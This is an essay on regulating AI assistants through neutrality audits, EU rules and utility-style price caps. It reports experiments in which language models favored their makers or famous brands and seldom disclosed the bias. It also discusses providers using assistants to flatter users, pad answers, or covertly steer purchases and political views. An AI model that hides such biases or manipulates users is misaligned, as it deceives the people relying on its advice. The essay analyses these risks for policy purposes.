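If the true rate were 20%, chance would typically move the result by about 1.26 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000)). The 6-point gap is about 4.7 standard errors, and a neutral assistant would show a gap that large only a few times in a million audits. The questions must be different, because a thousand rewordings of the same ten would provide much less evidence.

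A provider could keep its bias too small for the audit to detect. If the regulator acts only on gaps of three standard errors, a provider could go up to 23.8%, or 3.8 points above the neutral rate, without consequences. If people ask the assistant 100 million calendar questions a year and each extra recommendation is worth $2 to the provider, that bias would earn it $7.6 million. With 100,000 test questions, the limit would fall to about 0.38 points, worth $760,000. A larger audit can make small biases much less profitable, and asking an assistant 100,000 questions is cheap.

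The difficulty is the benchmark. If the fair figure were 24% instead of 20%, the same result of 26% would be only 1.5 standard errors too high, which would happen by chance in about one audit in fourteen. More test questions won't settle whether 20% or 24% is fair, and every way of choosing the figure has problems:

- Market share favors whichever calendar is already popular. It also rises if the assistant's bias wins users, so this year's bias would become part of next year's benchmark.
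- Experts could judge which calendar suits each user, but they will disagree by more than a few points. They would also have to decide whether to give the provider credit for a calendar that works best with the assistant because the same company made both.
- Other companies' models could answer the same questions, but they may share a preference for famous products.

An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by changing only the maker's name. She describes two calendars to the assistant, says that the provider makes the first one, and records which one it chooses. Then she swaps the makers' names and asks again. If the assistant's choice changes when the names are swapped, it is biased, whichever calendar is better.

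This test would catch what the airlines did before 1984 but miss what Apollo did in the 1990s. An assistant might ignore the maker's name and still heavily favor products that work smoothly with the assistant, as the provider's own calendar always does. The test also requires products that the auditor can describe from scratch, because it is harder to swap the names on a famous calendar that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

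### Evidence that models favor their makers

Recent experiments have changed only a name in this way. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 of them on eight models. In the basic version, a model had to write one of two AI models' names beside each word in a list of good words, such as "love", and bad words, such as "war".

On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and Gemini's with bad ones 98% of the time. Through the API, where it had no instructions about which model it was, the figure was 53%, about what chance would produce. The figure rose to 94% when the researchers added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini, meaning it preferred Gemini almost every time. The same thing happened with an invented model called Kingo. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent,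 and when told it was GPT, it showed no clear preference between the two.

So the preference depends mostly on the identity the model is given, not on the company that built it. An independent assistant that runs on OpenAI's model but introduces itself as Harbor might well favor Harbor. An auditor would therefore need to test the assistant people use, because the same model could look neutral through the API. Matching words to names is also very different from recommending a calendar, although Lehr and colleagues found a similar effect when models evaluated job candidates and AI products.

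*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects in its more realistic tests, and these differed by company. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Results were similar when a user considering a duller job at an AI company asked for research on whether interesting work matters.

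In another test, coding assistants graded answers that were all written by one model but labeled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT's, and OpenAI's Codex favored the GPT-labeled answers on one of the two sets. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Claude, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models. They also warn that many of the biases are small. Users would rarely notice the biases, though, because the models mostly didn't disclose them. In the investment test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased.

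*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports brand experiments that did not involve the models' makers. Three models each chose from ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from brands the researchers had invented. A neutral model would pick the real brand 10% of the time, but the models picked it in all 670 trials. When an invented brand's rating was just 0.075 stars higher, however, the models chose that brand half the time.

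Sellers can also change a model's recommendation without paying its provider, which a ban on such payments would not prevent. When Chu and Hou added made-up clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, the models recommended it over the real brand in 73% of trials. When the descriptions of all nine invented brands included such claims, the models went back to recommending the real brand about 94% of the time.

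None of these results shows that a company biased its model for profit. The brand preference looks like a by-product of training on text that mentions CeraVe often and the invented brands never, and model providers earn nothing from it. The self-preference in Lehr and colleagues' experiments also seems to be a by-product, since a company that wanted to promote itself is unlikely to want a preference that one line of instructions could transfer to a competitor. Claude's preference for Anthropic is the most ambiguous case because it favors the company, but OpenAI and Google have the same commercial motive, and their models did not show the bias in the investment test. The evidence that models will steer people for money comes from the earlier experiments, in which researchers or a fictional travel site instructed them to.

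Lawmakers would have to decide whether to treat unintended biases differently from deliberate steering. A ban on payments or on deliberate steering would not cover biases that are by-products, even when they are worth money to the provider. A duty judged only by the answers would cover them, just as the Elkins Act penalized railroads for departing from the published rate whatever their reasons. It would also give the provider a reason to look for biases it never intended. But such a duty depends on the benchmark, and a provider might face a penalty because its auditors had set the benchmark at 20% when 24% was fair.

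### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a rule about an assistant's answers could violate the First Amendment, which limits government control over what people and companies say. The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies could moderate posts. The Texas law declared the largest platforms common carriers and prohibited them from removing posts based on the viewpoint expressed.

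The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed like Facebook's is protected expression, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. The case for protection seems even stronger for an assistant, since it writes its own answers.

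A company's free-speech claim is weaker if nobody there chose what its model wrote. The *Moody* majority left open how the law treats feeds that only follow users' behavior, and Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI system. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida issued a ruling, not binding on other courts, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

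Sabre made a related argument in the reservation system proceedings, though it was disputing whether the rules could cover it, not whether its displays were speech. It argued that it differed from a human travel agent because its system worked automatically. The Department of Transportation answered that people had chosen how to rank the flights. An AI company that claims a recommendation was its own editorial judgment might similarly find it harder to argue that any favoritism was an accident of training.

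The main reply to the free-speech objection is that governments may regulate commercial steering. The department defended its own ban on biased displays in 2004 with three arguments:

- The government may regulate business conduct, such as a deal to disadvantage a competitor, even when the conduct involves speech.
- The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that misleads people, and experience had shown that biased displays misled agents and travelers.
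- Even if the displays were not misleading, the ban would pass the Supreme Court's test for commercial speech. The government had a substantial interest, the ban directly served it, and it went no further than was reasonable. Systems could still list every flight and sell advertising.

A regulator made these arguments to defend its own rule, but they apply well to a ban on undisclosed payments. The hotel commission is a business deal, and hiding it misleads the traveler. A disclosure rule like the current one for flights would be even easier to defend.

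A ban on self-preferencing, where an assistant favors its own company's products, is more legally doubtful. The company could argue that its assistant's choice of the best calendar app is an opinion, and American trial courts have treated search rankings as protected opinion in some cases. The government would reply that the company is promoting its own product, which is close to advertising. A ban limited to hidden favoritism would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that required the assistant to recommend other calendars.

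A viewpoint rule would probably fail in court because its purpose would be to change the balance of opinions people hear, which the *Moody* majority ruled out. Chatbots are not social media feeds, but it is hard to see why the government should have more power over an answer that a company's own model wrote than over the company's arrangement of other people's posts.

### The European ban on self-preferencing

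The European Union already bans some self-preferencing under the Digital Markets Act of 2022. De Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, traces the ban to the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission found in 2017 that Google had favored its own price-comparison service in search results. The EU's highest court did not uphold that decision until 2024, and lawmakers wrote the Act partly because such cases are slow.

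Under Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a "gatekeeper" may not rank its own products and services above similar ones from other companies. The Act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants by name and applies even when the user receives only one result. If an assistant mentions its maker's own calendar first in a spoken answer, that could therefore count as ranking it first.

But the ban binds only companies that the Commission has designated for a particular service. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

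- annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, with operations in at least three member states;
- more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU;
- those user numbers in each of the last three years.

De Streel counts seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the seven, and none of the 23 services is a virtual assistant. To be covered, a chatbot also has to fit one of the ten kinds of service that the Act lists, and generative AI is not one of them.

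In April 2026, the Commission decided in its first review of the Act not to add generative AI to the list, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports, and it considered substantial changes premature. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission will still enforce the Act where AI is built into a designated service, or where an AI product could count as a virtual assistant or another listed service. Google Search is already a designated service, so the ban should cover the AI summaries at the top of its results. The ban does not cover a separate chatbot unless the Commission can fit it into an existing category. The ICLE, a research center generally skeptical of such regulation, notes that scholars disagree about whether a broad reading of the Act could cover chatbots or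 whether lawmakers would have to amend it.

ChatGPT may be getting closer to one of those categories. On August 31 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That law requires risk assessments, independent audits and access to data, but not neutral ranking. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the Digital Markets Act's threshold of 45 million, but it may be too new to have passed that number for the required three years. The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad software.

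So far the Commission has used the Digital Markets Act mainly to help assistants compete. In July it ordered Google to open Android phones to other companies' AI assistants and to share search data with competitors (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). The order should make switching assistants easier, but it does not regulate what assistants recommend.

If the Commission designated ChatGPT, Article 6(5) would clearly apply when ChatGPT put an OpenAI product ahead of another company's similar product. The Lisbon hotel would be a harder case, because OpenAI does not own hotels. The woman planning her trip would have to rely on the article's second sentence, which requires a gatekeeper's ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Recommending the hotel in return for a secret commission would seem to violate that requirement.

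## Price regulation and the incentive to increase use

A neutrality rule forbids certain profitable recommendations, but they remain profitable for a provider that isn't caught. Price regulation could instead change how much a provider gains when users talk longer, stay subscribed or buy what the assistant suggests. People in the industry also compare AI to utilities. Sitaraman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Electric companies have usually wanted their customers to use more, and regulators have tried several ways of changing that.

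### How a commission sets a utility's revenue

About three quarters of American customers get their electricity from a private monopoly that a state commission regulates. The commission lets the company collect enough to cover its costs and pay its investors:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation gradually pays back the money investors put into power lines and plants, and the last term pays them for the use of that money in the meantime.

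A hypothetical utility has $200 million of invested capital and an allowed return of 10%, or $20 million a year. Its annual costs are $20 million for fuel, $42 million for other operations, $10 million for depreciation and $8 million for taxes. These add up to an allowed revenue of $100 million. If the commission expects the utility to sell 1,000 million units of electricity, the price will be 10 cents a unit.

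The commission sets the price in a hearing called a rate case and then usually leaves it unchanged for several years. The most disputed number is the return for shareholders, because nobody can look up what return they would accept. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) report in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* that commissions approve almost exactly the interest costs that utilities request, but often approve a much lower return for shareholders than requested.

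### Why a utility may build too much

Suppose investors would accept a 7% return because they could earn about that elsewhere at similar risk, but the commission allows 10%. Every summer, part of the utility's network overloads. The company could fix this by paying some large customers $1 million a year to use less electricity on hot afternoons, or by building a $20 million substation that lasts 40 years.

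The payments are an operating cost, so customers reimburse them and shareholders gain nothing. The substation adds $500,000 a year in depreciation and $2 million in allowed return, so customers pay $2.5 million a year. Shareholders would have accepted a return of $1.4 million, so they gain $600,000 a year. The company will therefore prefer the substation, although it costs customers two and a half times as much as the payments.

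Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that this holds generally for a monopoly that maximizes profit under a limit on its rate of return. In the standard notation, *r* is the cost of capital, *s* is the higher return that the regulator allows, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. The firm then chooses its equipment as if capital cost it only

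*r* − λ(*s* − *r*) ÷ (1 − λ)

If capital costs 7%, the allowed return is 10% and λ is one half, the firm plans as if capital cost 4%. It therefore uses too much capital and too little of other inputs for the amount it produces. If the allowed return equals the cost of capital, the firm gains nothing from building more.

Averch and Johnson also found that such a firm has a reason to expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss. Suppose the utility invests $100 million in a second business that earns $5 million, when investors require $7 million. If the regulator counts all the capital together, the utility is allowed to earn $10 million more in total, so it can collect the other $5 million from its electricity customers and come out $3 million ahead. This may drive competitors out of the second business.

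An AI provider under the same formula would have both incentives. If the regulator counted training as an investment, the provider would gain by training a larger model than its customers need. If the regulator also counted the provider's own apps, the provider would gain by building a calendar or travel service that loses money, and it would then have more products of its own to favor. Both results require customers who can't leave when the price goes up, which is much truer of households buying electricity than of developers choosing a model.

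Economists looked for this effect for decades, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis say the earlier evidence seemed quite weak. Their study covers four decades of rate cases for all the major American electric and gas utilities. Over the last three of those decades, regulators approved returns for shareholders that were one to five percentage points above the study's estimates of what shareholders required. A utility owned 3% to 4% more capital when this gap widened by one percentage point.

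The comparison can't fully separate cause and effect, since a commission that wants a new grid may grant a higher return to encourage it. Extra investment also adds less to bills than the theory might suggest. The paper's estimate of the excess cost to consumers is about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion, and most of it comes from the generous return itself. For the invented utility, one more percentage point of return on its $200 million of capital costs customers $2 million a year, while 3.5% more capital adds $7 million of assets, on which the return is less than $800,000.

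### Why a utility wants to sell more between rate cases

The commission's $100 million is a forecast. Once it has set the price at 10 cents, the company keeps whatever it collects until the next rate case. The company's fixed costs, including the $20 million return, are $80 million. Only fuel, at 2 cents a unit, varies with sales, so each extra unit adds 8 cents of profit. If the company sells 1% more, or 10 million units, it gains $0.8 million before tax, which is 4% of its return. If its customers insulate their homes and use 1% less, it loses the same amount.

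RAP's *Revenue Regulation and Decoupling* (2016), a guide for regulators, calls this the throughput incentive. According to the guide, shareholders' return may be only 5% to 10% of a utility's revenue, so small changes in sales cause large changes in profit. Many commissions strengthen the incentive by letting utilities pass fuel costs on to customers. The company then earns its 8 cents on every extra unit, even if it has to buy expensive power to supply that unit.

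The company could also raise its profit by cutting costs, but RAP points out that costs can fall only so far before service suffers and that selling more is easier.

### Separating revenue from sales

The price creates the incentive to sell more, so a commission can instead fix the revenue and let the price change. Regulators call this decoupling. The invented utility may now collect $80 million for its fixed costs, however much it sells, plus the cost of fuel. If sales rise by 1%, the part of the price that pays for fixed costs falls from 8 cents to 7.92 cents. If sales fall by 1%, it rises to 8.08 cents. The company collects $80 million either way, so it no longer gains by selling more.

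Many commissions instead fix the revenue per customer, because the cost of running a network depends more on how many homes it serves than on how much each one uses. The company still gains from adding a customer, but not from persuading an existing one to use more. RAP stresses that decoupling removes a utility's reason to resist helping customers save, but gives it no positive reason to help them.

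Studies suggest that revenue decoupling reduces electricity use, at some cost. von Loessl and Wetzel (2019), in *Revenue decoupling and energy consumption*, compared 209 American electric utilities from 2001 to 2015 and found that decoupling was associated with about 3.75% lower electricity use. Kahn-Lang (2016), in *Effects of Electric Utility Decoupling on Energy Efficiency*, also found lower household use, along with more spending on programs that help customers save. Datta (2019), in *Decoupling and demand-side management*, estimated this extra spending at about $16 per customer.

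The drawback is higher prices. Brucal and Tarui (2021), in *The effects of utility revenue decoupling on electricity prices*, found that household prices grew about four percentage points faster in the first year after decoupling than at similar utilities without it. Prices rose when sales fell but did not fall as readily when sales rose.

States that adopt decoupling often promote energy saving in other ways too, which may explain some of the reduction in use. Von Loessl and Wetzel controlled for one of these, a state energy efficiency target, but could not control for all of them.

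They also found an exception among a few utilities that removed their own incentive to sell more by charging a high fixed monthly fee and very little per unit. Their customers used almost 5% more electricity than expected, presumably because each additional unit cost so little. A flat-fee AI subscription has the same structure, with no charge to the user for each additional message.

### Price caps and the quality of service

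Telephone regulators took another approach, the price cap. The regulator sets a maximum price that rises each year by inflation minus expected productivity growth. With inflation at 3% and expected productivity growth of 2%, the cap rises by 1%. A company that cuts its costs faster than expected keeps the difference, so it has no reason to overbuild. It also keeps the savings from slower line repairs.

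The record for telephones is better than that might suggest. Abel (2000), reviewing studies of American states, concluded that price caps were associated with lower prices, higher productivity and more modern networks, but that the results for quality were mixed. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, studied price caps and related rules from 1991 to 2002. Companies under such rules installed new lines faster and had fewer reports of trouble, but missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix the problems customers reported.

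Price regulation worked less well for cable television. Congress reintroduced price controls in 1992, and the FCC told cable companies to cut their basic prices by up to 10%, and later by up to 17%. But the companies chose which channels to include in the basic package. In *Rate Regulation and the Quality of Cable Television*, Hazlett describes how they moved popular channels out of the controlled package and sold them separately. One system on Staten Island removed six channels, including Discovery and the Cartoon Network, and cut the price of the basic package by $1.60 a month, but charged subscribers $3 to get the six channels back.

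In their place, cable companies added channels that cost them little. Home shopping channels were especially attractive when regulators limited what viewers paid, because these channels paid the cable companies to carry them. An AI provider with a capped subscription fee could similarly take payments from advertisers and hotels that want to reach its users.

Hazlett warns that the evidence was still thin when he wrote, soon after the change. Crawford (2014), in *Cable Regulation in the Internet Era*, later surveyed four decades of cable regulation. He found that periods of price control brought slightly lower prices and possibly lower quality, and that the few available estimates suggest consumers preferred the unregulated service. He attributes this to the fact that cable companies can easily change the quality of their service and regulators cannot control it.

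### Three price rules for an AI provider

Every price rule limits some of a provider's sources of income and leaves others unrestricted. The table assumes that the regulated price is above the provider's cost of serving one more request.

| Rule | Longer conversations | Keeping users longer | Ads and commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the price per token | Profitable | Profitable | Profitable |
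| Cap on the monthly fee | Costly, unless ads pay for them | Profitable, but less so | Profitable |
| Cap on total revenue, including ads | Costly | No gain once the provider reaches the cap | No gain once the provider reaches the cap |
| Cap on revenue per user, including ads | Costly | Profitable | No gain once the provider reaches the cap |

A regulated token price would recreate the throughput incentive almost exactly. Suppose the cap is $10 per million tokens and each million costs the provider $4 (both figures are invented). A developer's app produces 10 million answers a month. If the model makes each answer 200 tokens longer, the developer pays $20,000 more a month and the provider earns $12,000 more. An unregulated provider also gains from longer answers, but it can charge more for a better model. A cap limits that option, so the provider would rely more on selling extra tokens to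 raise its profit.

Padding is wasteful rather than manipulative, and developers can measure it and stop it. The risk to users is greater when the model prolongs the conversation, for example by ending every answer with a question. A developer that charges a flat fee would want to stop this because it pays for the tokens, but one that sells ads might not.

Under **a regulated monthly fee**, as under an unregulated flat fee, extra messages cost the provider money. The provider still gains from keeping subscribers, but it gains less. In the earlier example, flattery that raised monthly renewals from 90% to 92% added about $36 to the $170 that a $20 subscriber brought in. If a regulator cuts the fee to $15, the same subscriber brings in $120 and the flattery adds about $24. The provider would still choose to flatter, even though the gain is a third smaller.

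The lower fee also makes commissions less risky to pursue, because each subscriber is worth less. At $15 a month, a provider that persuades subscribers to buy sponsored products can lose up to one in 117 of them before the lost fees outweigh the commissions, compared with one in 165 at the higher fee. A fee cap would weaken the incentive to flatter users and strengthen the incentive to steer their purchases, much as controls on cable prices made home shopping channels more attractive to cable operators.

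**A revenue cap that counts advertising** is the only one of these rules that would remove the financial reward for increasing engagement. Suppose a regulator allows a provider $100 million a year from all sources, and the provider expects $70 million in fees and $30 million from ads. If it makes the assistant more flattering and longer conversations raise ad revenue to $36 million, it has to return the extra $6 million through lower fees. It also has to pay for the extra messages, so its profit falls. Commissions would count toward the cap too, so the provider would gain nothing by recommending a hotel that pays it.

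This depends on the cap covering every way the provider can profit. A provider that favored its own calendar app could collect the benefit in a part of the business that the regulator doesn't count, and a hotel chain could pay for favorable treatment by buying AI subscriptions for its staff at an inflated price. Cable companies escaped price controls by moving channels to packages that the controls did not cover.

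The cap also has to be low enough for the provider to reach it. A provider that is allowed $100 million and collects $80 million keeps every extra advertising dollar until it reaches the limit. Electric regulators avoid this problem through decoupling, which sets a floor under revenue as well as a ceiling by raising the price when sales fall short. That works because households can't switch to another power line. If an AI provider raised its fee to make up for lost users, more would leave, and it would soon have very few people paying the higher fee.

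A fixed cap on total revenue would also leave the provider little reason to be useful. Once it reached the cap, it would gain nothing from new users and would save money if its heaviest users left. A regulator could raise the cap for each additional user, as many electric commissions do. The provider would then once again earn more by keeping users, and an assistant can keep them by flattering them.

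### Falling costs, losses and quality

All these rules need a regulator that knows roughly what the service costs. Electricity costs change slowly, but the cost of running AI models can fall quickly. If a regulator sets the price at $10 per million tokens when the cost is $8, and a more efficient model halves the cost within a year, the profit on a million tokens rises from $2 to $6. The reward for longer answers then stays three times as high until the next price review.

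A regulator could build a large expected productivity gain into a price cap, but it would have to guess the size of the gain. If the guess were too high, the provider would lose money on every answer and want users to ask fewer questions.

Companies also influence when reviews happen. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities let rate cases run longer when the existing return favored them and sought new cases sooner when it did not. Approved returns rose quickly when the cost of capital went up and fell slowly when it went down. A provider whose costs keep dropping would have a strong reason to put off reviews.

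Forecasting demand would be equally difficult. According to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it expected about 30 gigawatts of demand, then cut the forecast to about 13. Revenue from AI services may be even harder to predict. ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue tripled between the end of August and early December 2026, so any cap based on the August figure would have been far out of date by December.

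Many AI companies have also lost money while growing, and the formula does little to constrain a company that does not cover its costs. If a provider collects $10 billion and spends $13 billion, its allowed revenue would exceed its actual revenue, so the regulation would have no effect. A regulator could impose a lower cap anyway, but the company would then need money from another source, most obviously advertising.

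The regulator would also have to decide how long a model lasts in order to spread its training cost over those years. A $1 billion training run adds $500 million a year to allowed revenue if spread over two years, and $200 million if spread over five, before any return to investors. The provider would know much more than the regulator about when it planned to replace the model.

Any cap also gives the provider a reason to reduce quality. Electricity regulators can measure how often the power fails and how long it stays off, and some fine companies that do badly. An AI regulator could measure outages and delays in the same way. It would be much harder to detect that the provider had shortened the assistant's reasoning time or started sending difficult questions to a cheaper model.

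Honest advice is part of quality too, and a regulator that could measure it reliably could regulate it directly, without controlling prices. Regulating quality would also face legal limits. Hazlett notes that federal rules and the Constitution kept cable regulators from controlling the quality of programs, and an assistant's answers would probably have at least as much protection.

### How utilities turned persuasion on the public

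Price regulation also changes whom a company needs to persuade. The invented utility would gain $2 million a year if its commission raised the allowed return from 10% to 11%, and $0.8 million if it sold 1% more electricity. The company would therefore gain more from persuading the commission, or the politicians and voters who choose its members, than from any likely increase in sales.

The company also has an interest in remaining a private monopoly. According to a column in RTO Insider, utilities that earn more than their cost of capital have an incentive "to fight like cats and dogs" to keep and expand what they own.

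In the 1920s, private electric utilities faced the threat of public ownership, as many towns ran their own electric systems or were considering it. The industry's trade group, the National Electric Light Association, represented more than 500 of the largest private utilities, which produced over 90% of the country's electricity. DeSmog (2023), drawing on a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the group tried to turn Americans against city-owned power. It had school and university textbooks rewritten, courted and paid friendly professors, and ran campaigns disguised as grassroots movements.

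In 1928 the Senate directed the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the utility industry. TIME's *Power Probe* reported that the first phase covered the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press, before investigators turned to the companies' finances. The hearings took seven years and filled 96 volumes. According to the FTC's history of the inquiry, the *New York Times* ran five front-page headlines about ties between utilities and newspapers in May 1931 alone.

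The investigation helped bring about several laws, including the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, but these dealt mainly with financial abuses. Persuasion by utilities seems to have remained a concern. In 1937 a Senate committee reported on a resolution directing the FTC to investigate private utilities' alleged efforts to control opinion about public ownership (Wheeler 1937, *Electric utilities*).

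In more recent cases, companies have tried to influence officials rather than textbooks. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted paying millions of dollars to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House in return for favorable legislation. The resulting law subsidized two nuclear plants run by a former subsidiary. It also let FirstEnergy's utilities lock in their 2018 revenue through a form of decoupling. The company had sought for its own benefit the kind of rule that other states imposed to protect customers.

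The Illinois electric company ComEd admitted in 2020 that it had arranged jobs, contracts and payments for associates of the speaker of the state House while he could influence laws that affected its profits. Cases like this show how much a regulated company can gain from a single friendly official. They do not prove that price regulation causes corruption, since unregulated companies bribe politicians too.

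### Whether a regulated provider would steer political views

An AI provider has little commercial reason to care what its users think about the minimum wage. If a commission set its prices, the provider would have a reason to care what users think about a narrower set of questions, such as whether the commission is too strict, whether the government should run its own AI service, or, in American states that elect commissioners, who should win. If the provider had $50 billion of regulated capital, one extra percentage point of return would be worth $500 million a year.

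The provider would also have an easier way to reach people, because an assistant answers voters directly. The electric companies had to work through publishers, professors and newspaper editors, any of whom could refuse or reveal the effort. Someone who asks whether a ballot measure on public AI is a good idea might get an accurate answer that mentions the risk of government waste first and leaves out the expected savings. Most people in the e-book experiment did not notice this kind of steering.

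Competition would be a weak defense. A provider that recommends bad hotels can lose users to one that recommends good ones, but on questions about public ownership or the allowed return, all the leading providers would have the same interest. The three leading providers' share of API spending is nearly as large as the trade group's share of electricity output was in the 1920s. A user who compared the providers' answers might find that they agreed and conclude that the answers were right.

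The danger may be limited. AI companies already have large stakes in politics, from copyright law to permits for data centers, so price regulation would add to an existing motive to influence it. A biased answer is also easier to discover than a payment to a professor, because anyone can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times. And if a company were caught using its product to campaign against its regulator, that same regulator would hear its next rate case.

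A provider's motive to influence its regulator depends partly on how much the regulator decides by judgment. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis discuss rules that would automatically update a utility's allowed return as market interest rates change. Under such a rule, a provider would gain less from influencing commissioners, but it would still have a strong reason to influence whoever wrote the formula.

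## The duty to serve everyone, including customers who manipulate

The duty to serve limits a provider's power to turn customers away, while neutrality and price rules restrain what the provider does itself. The duty would protect a startup whose product competes with the provider's own, but it could also protect a customer who wants to use the model to deceive people. American telephone companies have faced this problem with automated calls.

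### Why phone companies carried illegal robocalls

A robocall is an automated call that plays a recorded message. Some are useful, such as a school's warning that it will open late because of snow. Others come from scammers who pose as the tax authority and demand money. They often make a false number appear on caller ID, which is called spoofing.

In *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams*, Rupy (2013) testified to senators for the phone companies' trade association that the law obliged the companies to complete calls and did not let them decide for customers which ones to block. He had a point, as the FCC's draft order *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2017) traces the agency's opposition to blocking to a 1987 decision, with exceptions only in "rare and limited circumstances". The policy had a purpose, because some long-distance companies had avoided connecting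 calls to rural areas, where local companies charged them more.

Phone companies had little reason to want the illegal calls. Rupy said these calls often arrived without the information needed to bill for them, and a sudden burst could disrupt local service. The calls also angered customers, and the FCC later estimated that answering a single complaint could cost a phone company more than ten dollars.

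Phone companies faced other obstacles to blocking calls besides the duty. According to Rupy, a company saw only a burst of short calls and could not tell whether they came from a school or a swindler, and privacy law limited how far it could look into them. In June 2015, however, the FCC (2015) declared that nothing in the law stopped companies from offering blocking tools to customers who wanted them. The duty probably prevented some useful blocking, but it also gave companies a respectable excuse for not spending money on the problem.

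### How the FCC and Congress let carriers block calls

In November 2017 the FCC let phone companies block four kinds of calls without asking the person called. A company could block a call if the displayed number was invalid, if no phone company held it, or if a company held it but no customer used it (Federal Register, 2018). It could also block a call if the number's owner used that number only to receive calls and had asked for the block, as the tax authority might for its help lines. A company that blocked any other call still risked breaking the law.

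ZipDX, a company that commented on the plan, predicted that scammers would switch to other numbers. The FCC answered that stopping the most convincing fakes was still worthwhile.

In June 2019 the FCC went further and let phone companies block suspicious calls by default if they explained the program and let customers opt out (*Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2019). Companies could judge calls by their pattern, such as many very short calls in a row, but had to do so "in a non-discriminatory, competitively neutral manner".

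Six months later, and more than six years after Rupy's testimony, Congress passed the *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (TRACED Act). It required the FCC to make phone companies adopt a system for verifying caller ID. It also required a "safe harbor" that protects companies from liability if they rely on that system and block a legitimate call by mistake.

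Blocking may well have stopped many scams, but it is hard to tell how many from the available figures. The FCC's draft order cited an estimate of 2.4 billion robocalls a month in 2016, and YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, put the figure at about 4.4 billion a month in 2024. These estimates include appointment reminders and other lawful calls. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but complaint counts depend on how many people bother to complain. Complaints to the FCC had also fallen before the 2017 order, from more than 215,000 in 2014 to nearly 185,000 in the year from August 2016.

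### Text messages outside common carriage

In 2007 Verizon refused to let the abortion-rights group NARAL Pro-Choice America send text alerts to people who had signed up for them. It reversed itself after the *New York Times* reported the refusal. The advocacy group Public Knowledge then asked the FCC to impose common carrier duties on texting, and Twilio, whose software sends texts for businesses, later made a similar request.

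The FCC rejected both petitions in December 2018. In *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019), it classified text messages as information services, which are exempt from carrier duties, and argued that those duties would limit wireless companies' spam filtering. The agency's announcement, reprinted in The Pine Tree as *FCC Takes Action on Spam Robotext Messages* (2018), gives the spam rate for ordinary texts as less than 3%.

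That low rate is some evidence that filtering works, but wireless companies achieved it before the legal status of texting was settled, so the ruling did not cause it. Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who opposed the decision, said it gave consumers "no new ability to prevent robotexts", according to CommLawBlog's *FCC Classifies Texting as an Information Service* (2019).

She was at least partly right. By the FCC's count, complaints about unwanted texts rose from about 3,300 in 2015 to 18,900 in 2022. In 2023 the agency began requiring wireless companies to block some texts, while still maintaining that texting was not a common carrier service. The companies had been free to filter spam but not required to do it well, and they were also free to refuse another group like NARAL.

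### When the carrier takes a share

Robocalls cost phone companies money, but the companies profited from some other schemes. Callers to premium-rate numbers, which in the United States usually began with 900, paid extra for services like horoscopes and sex lines. The phone company billed them and kept part of the money. In 1992 Congress required sellers to disclose their prices and barred phone companies from disconnecting people who refused to pay these charges. The TRACED Act addresses a related scheme, the one-ring scam, in which a swindler lets a phone ring briefly so that its owner will call back and incur a charge.

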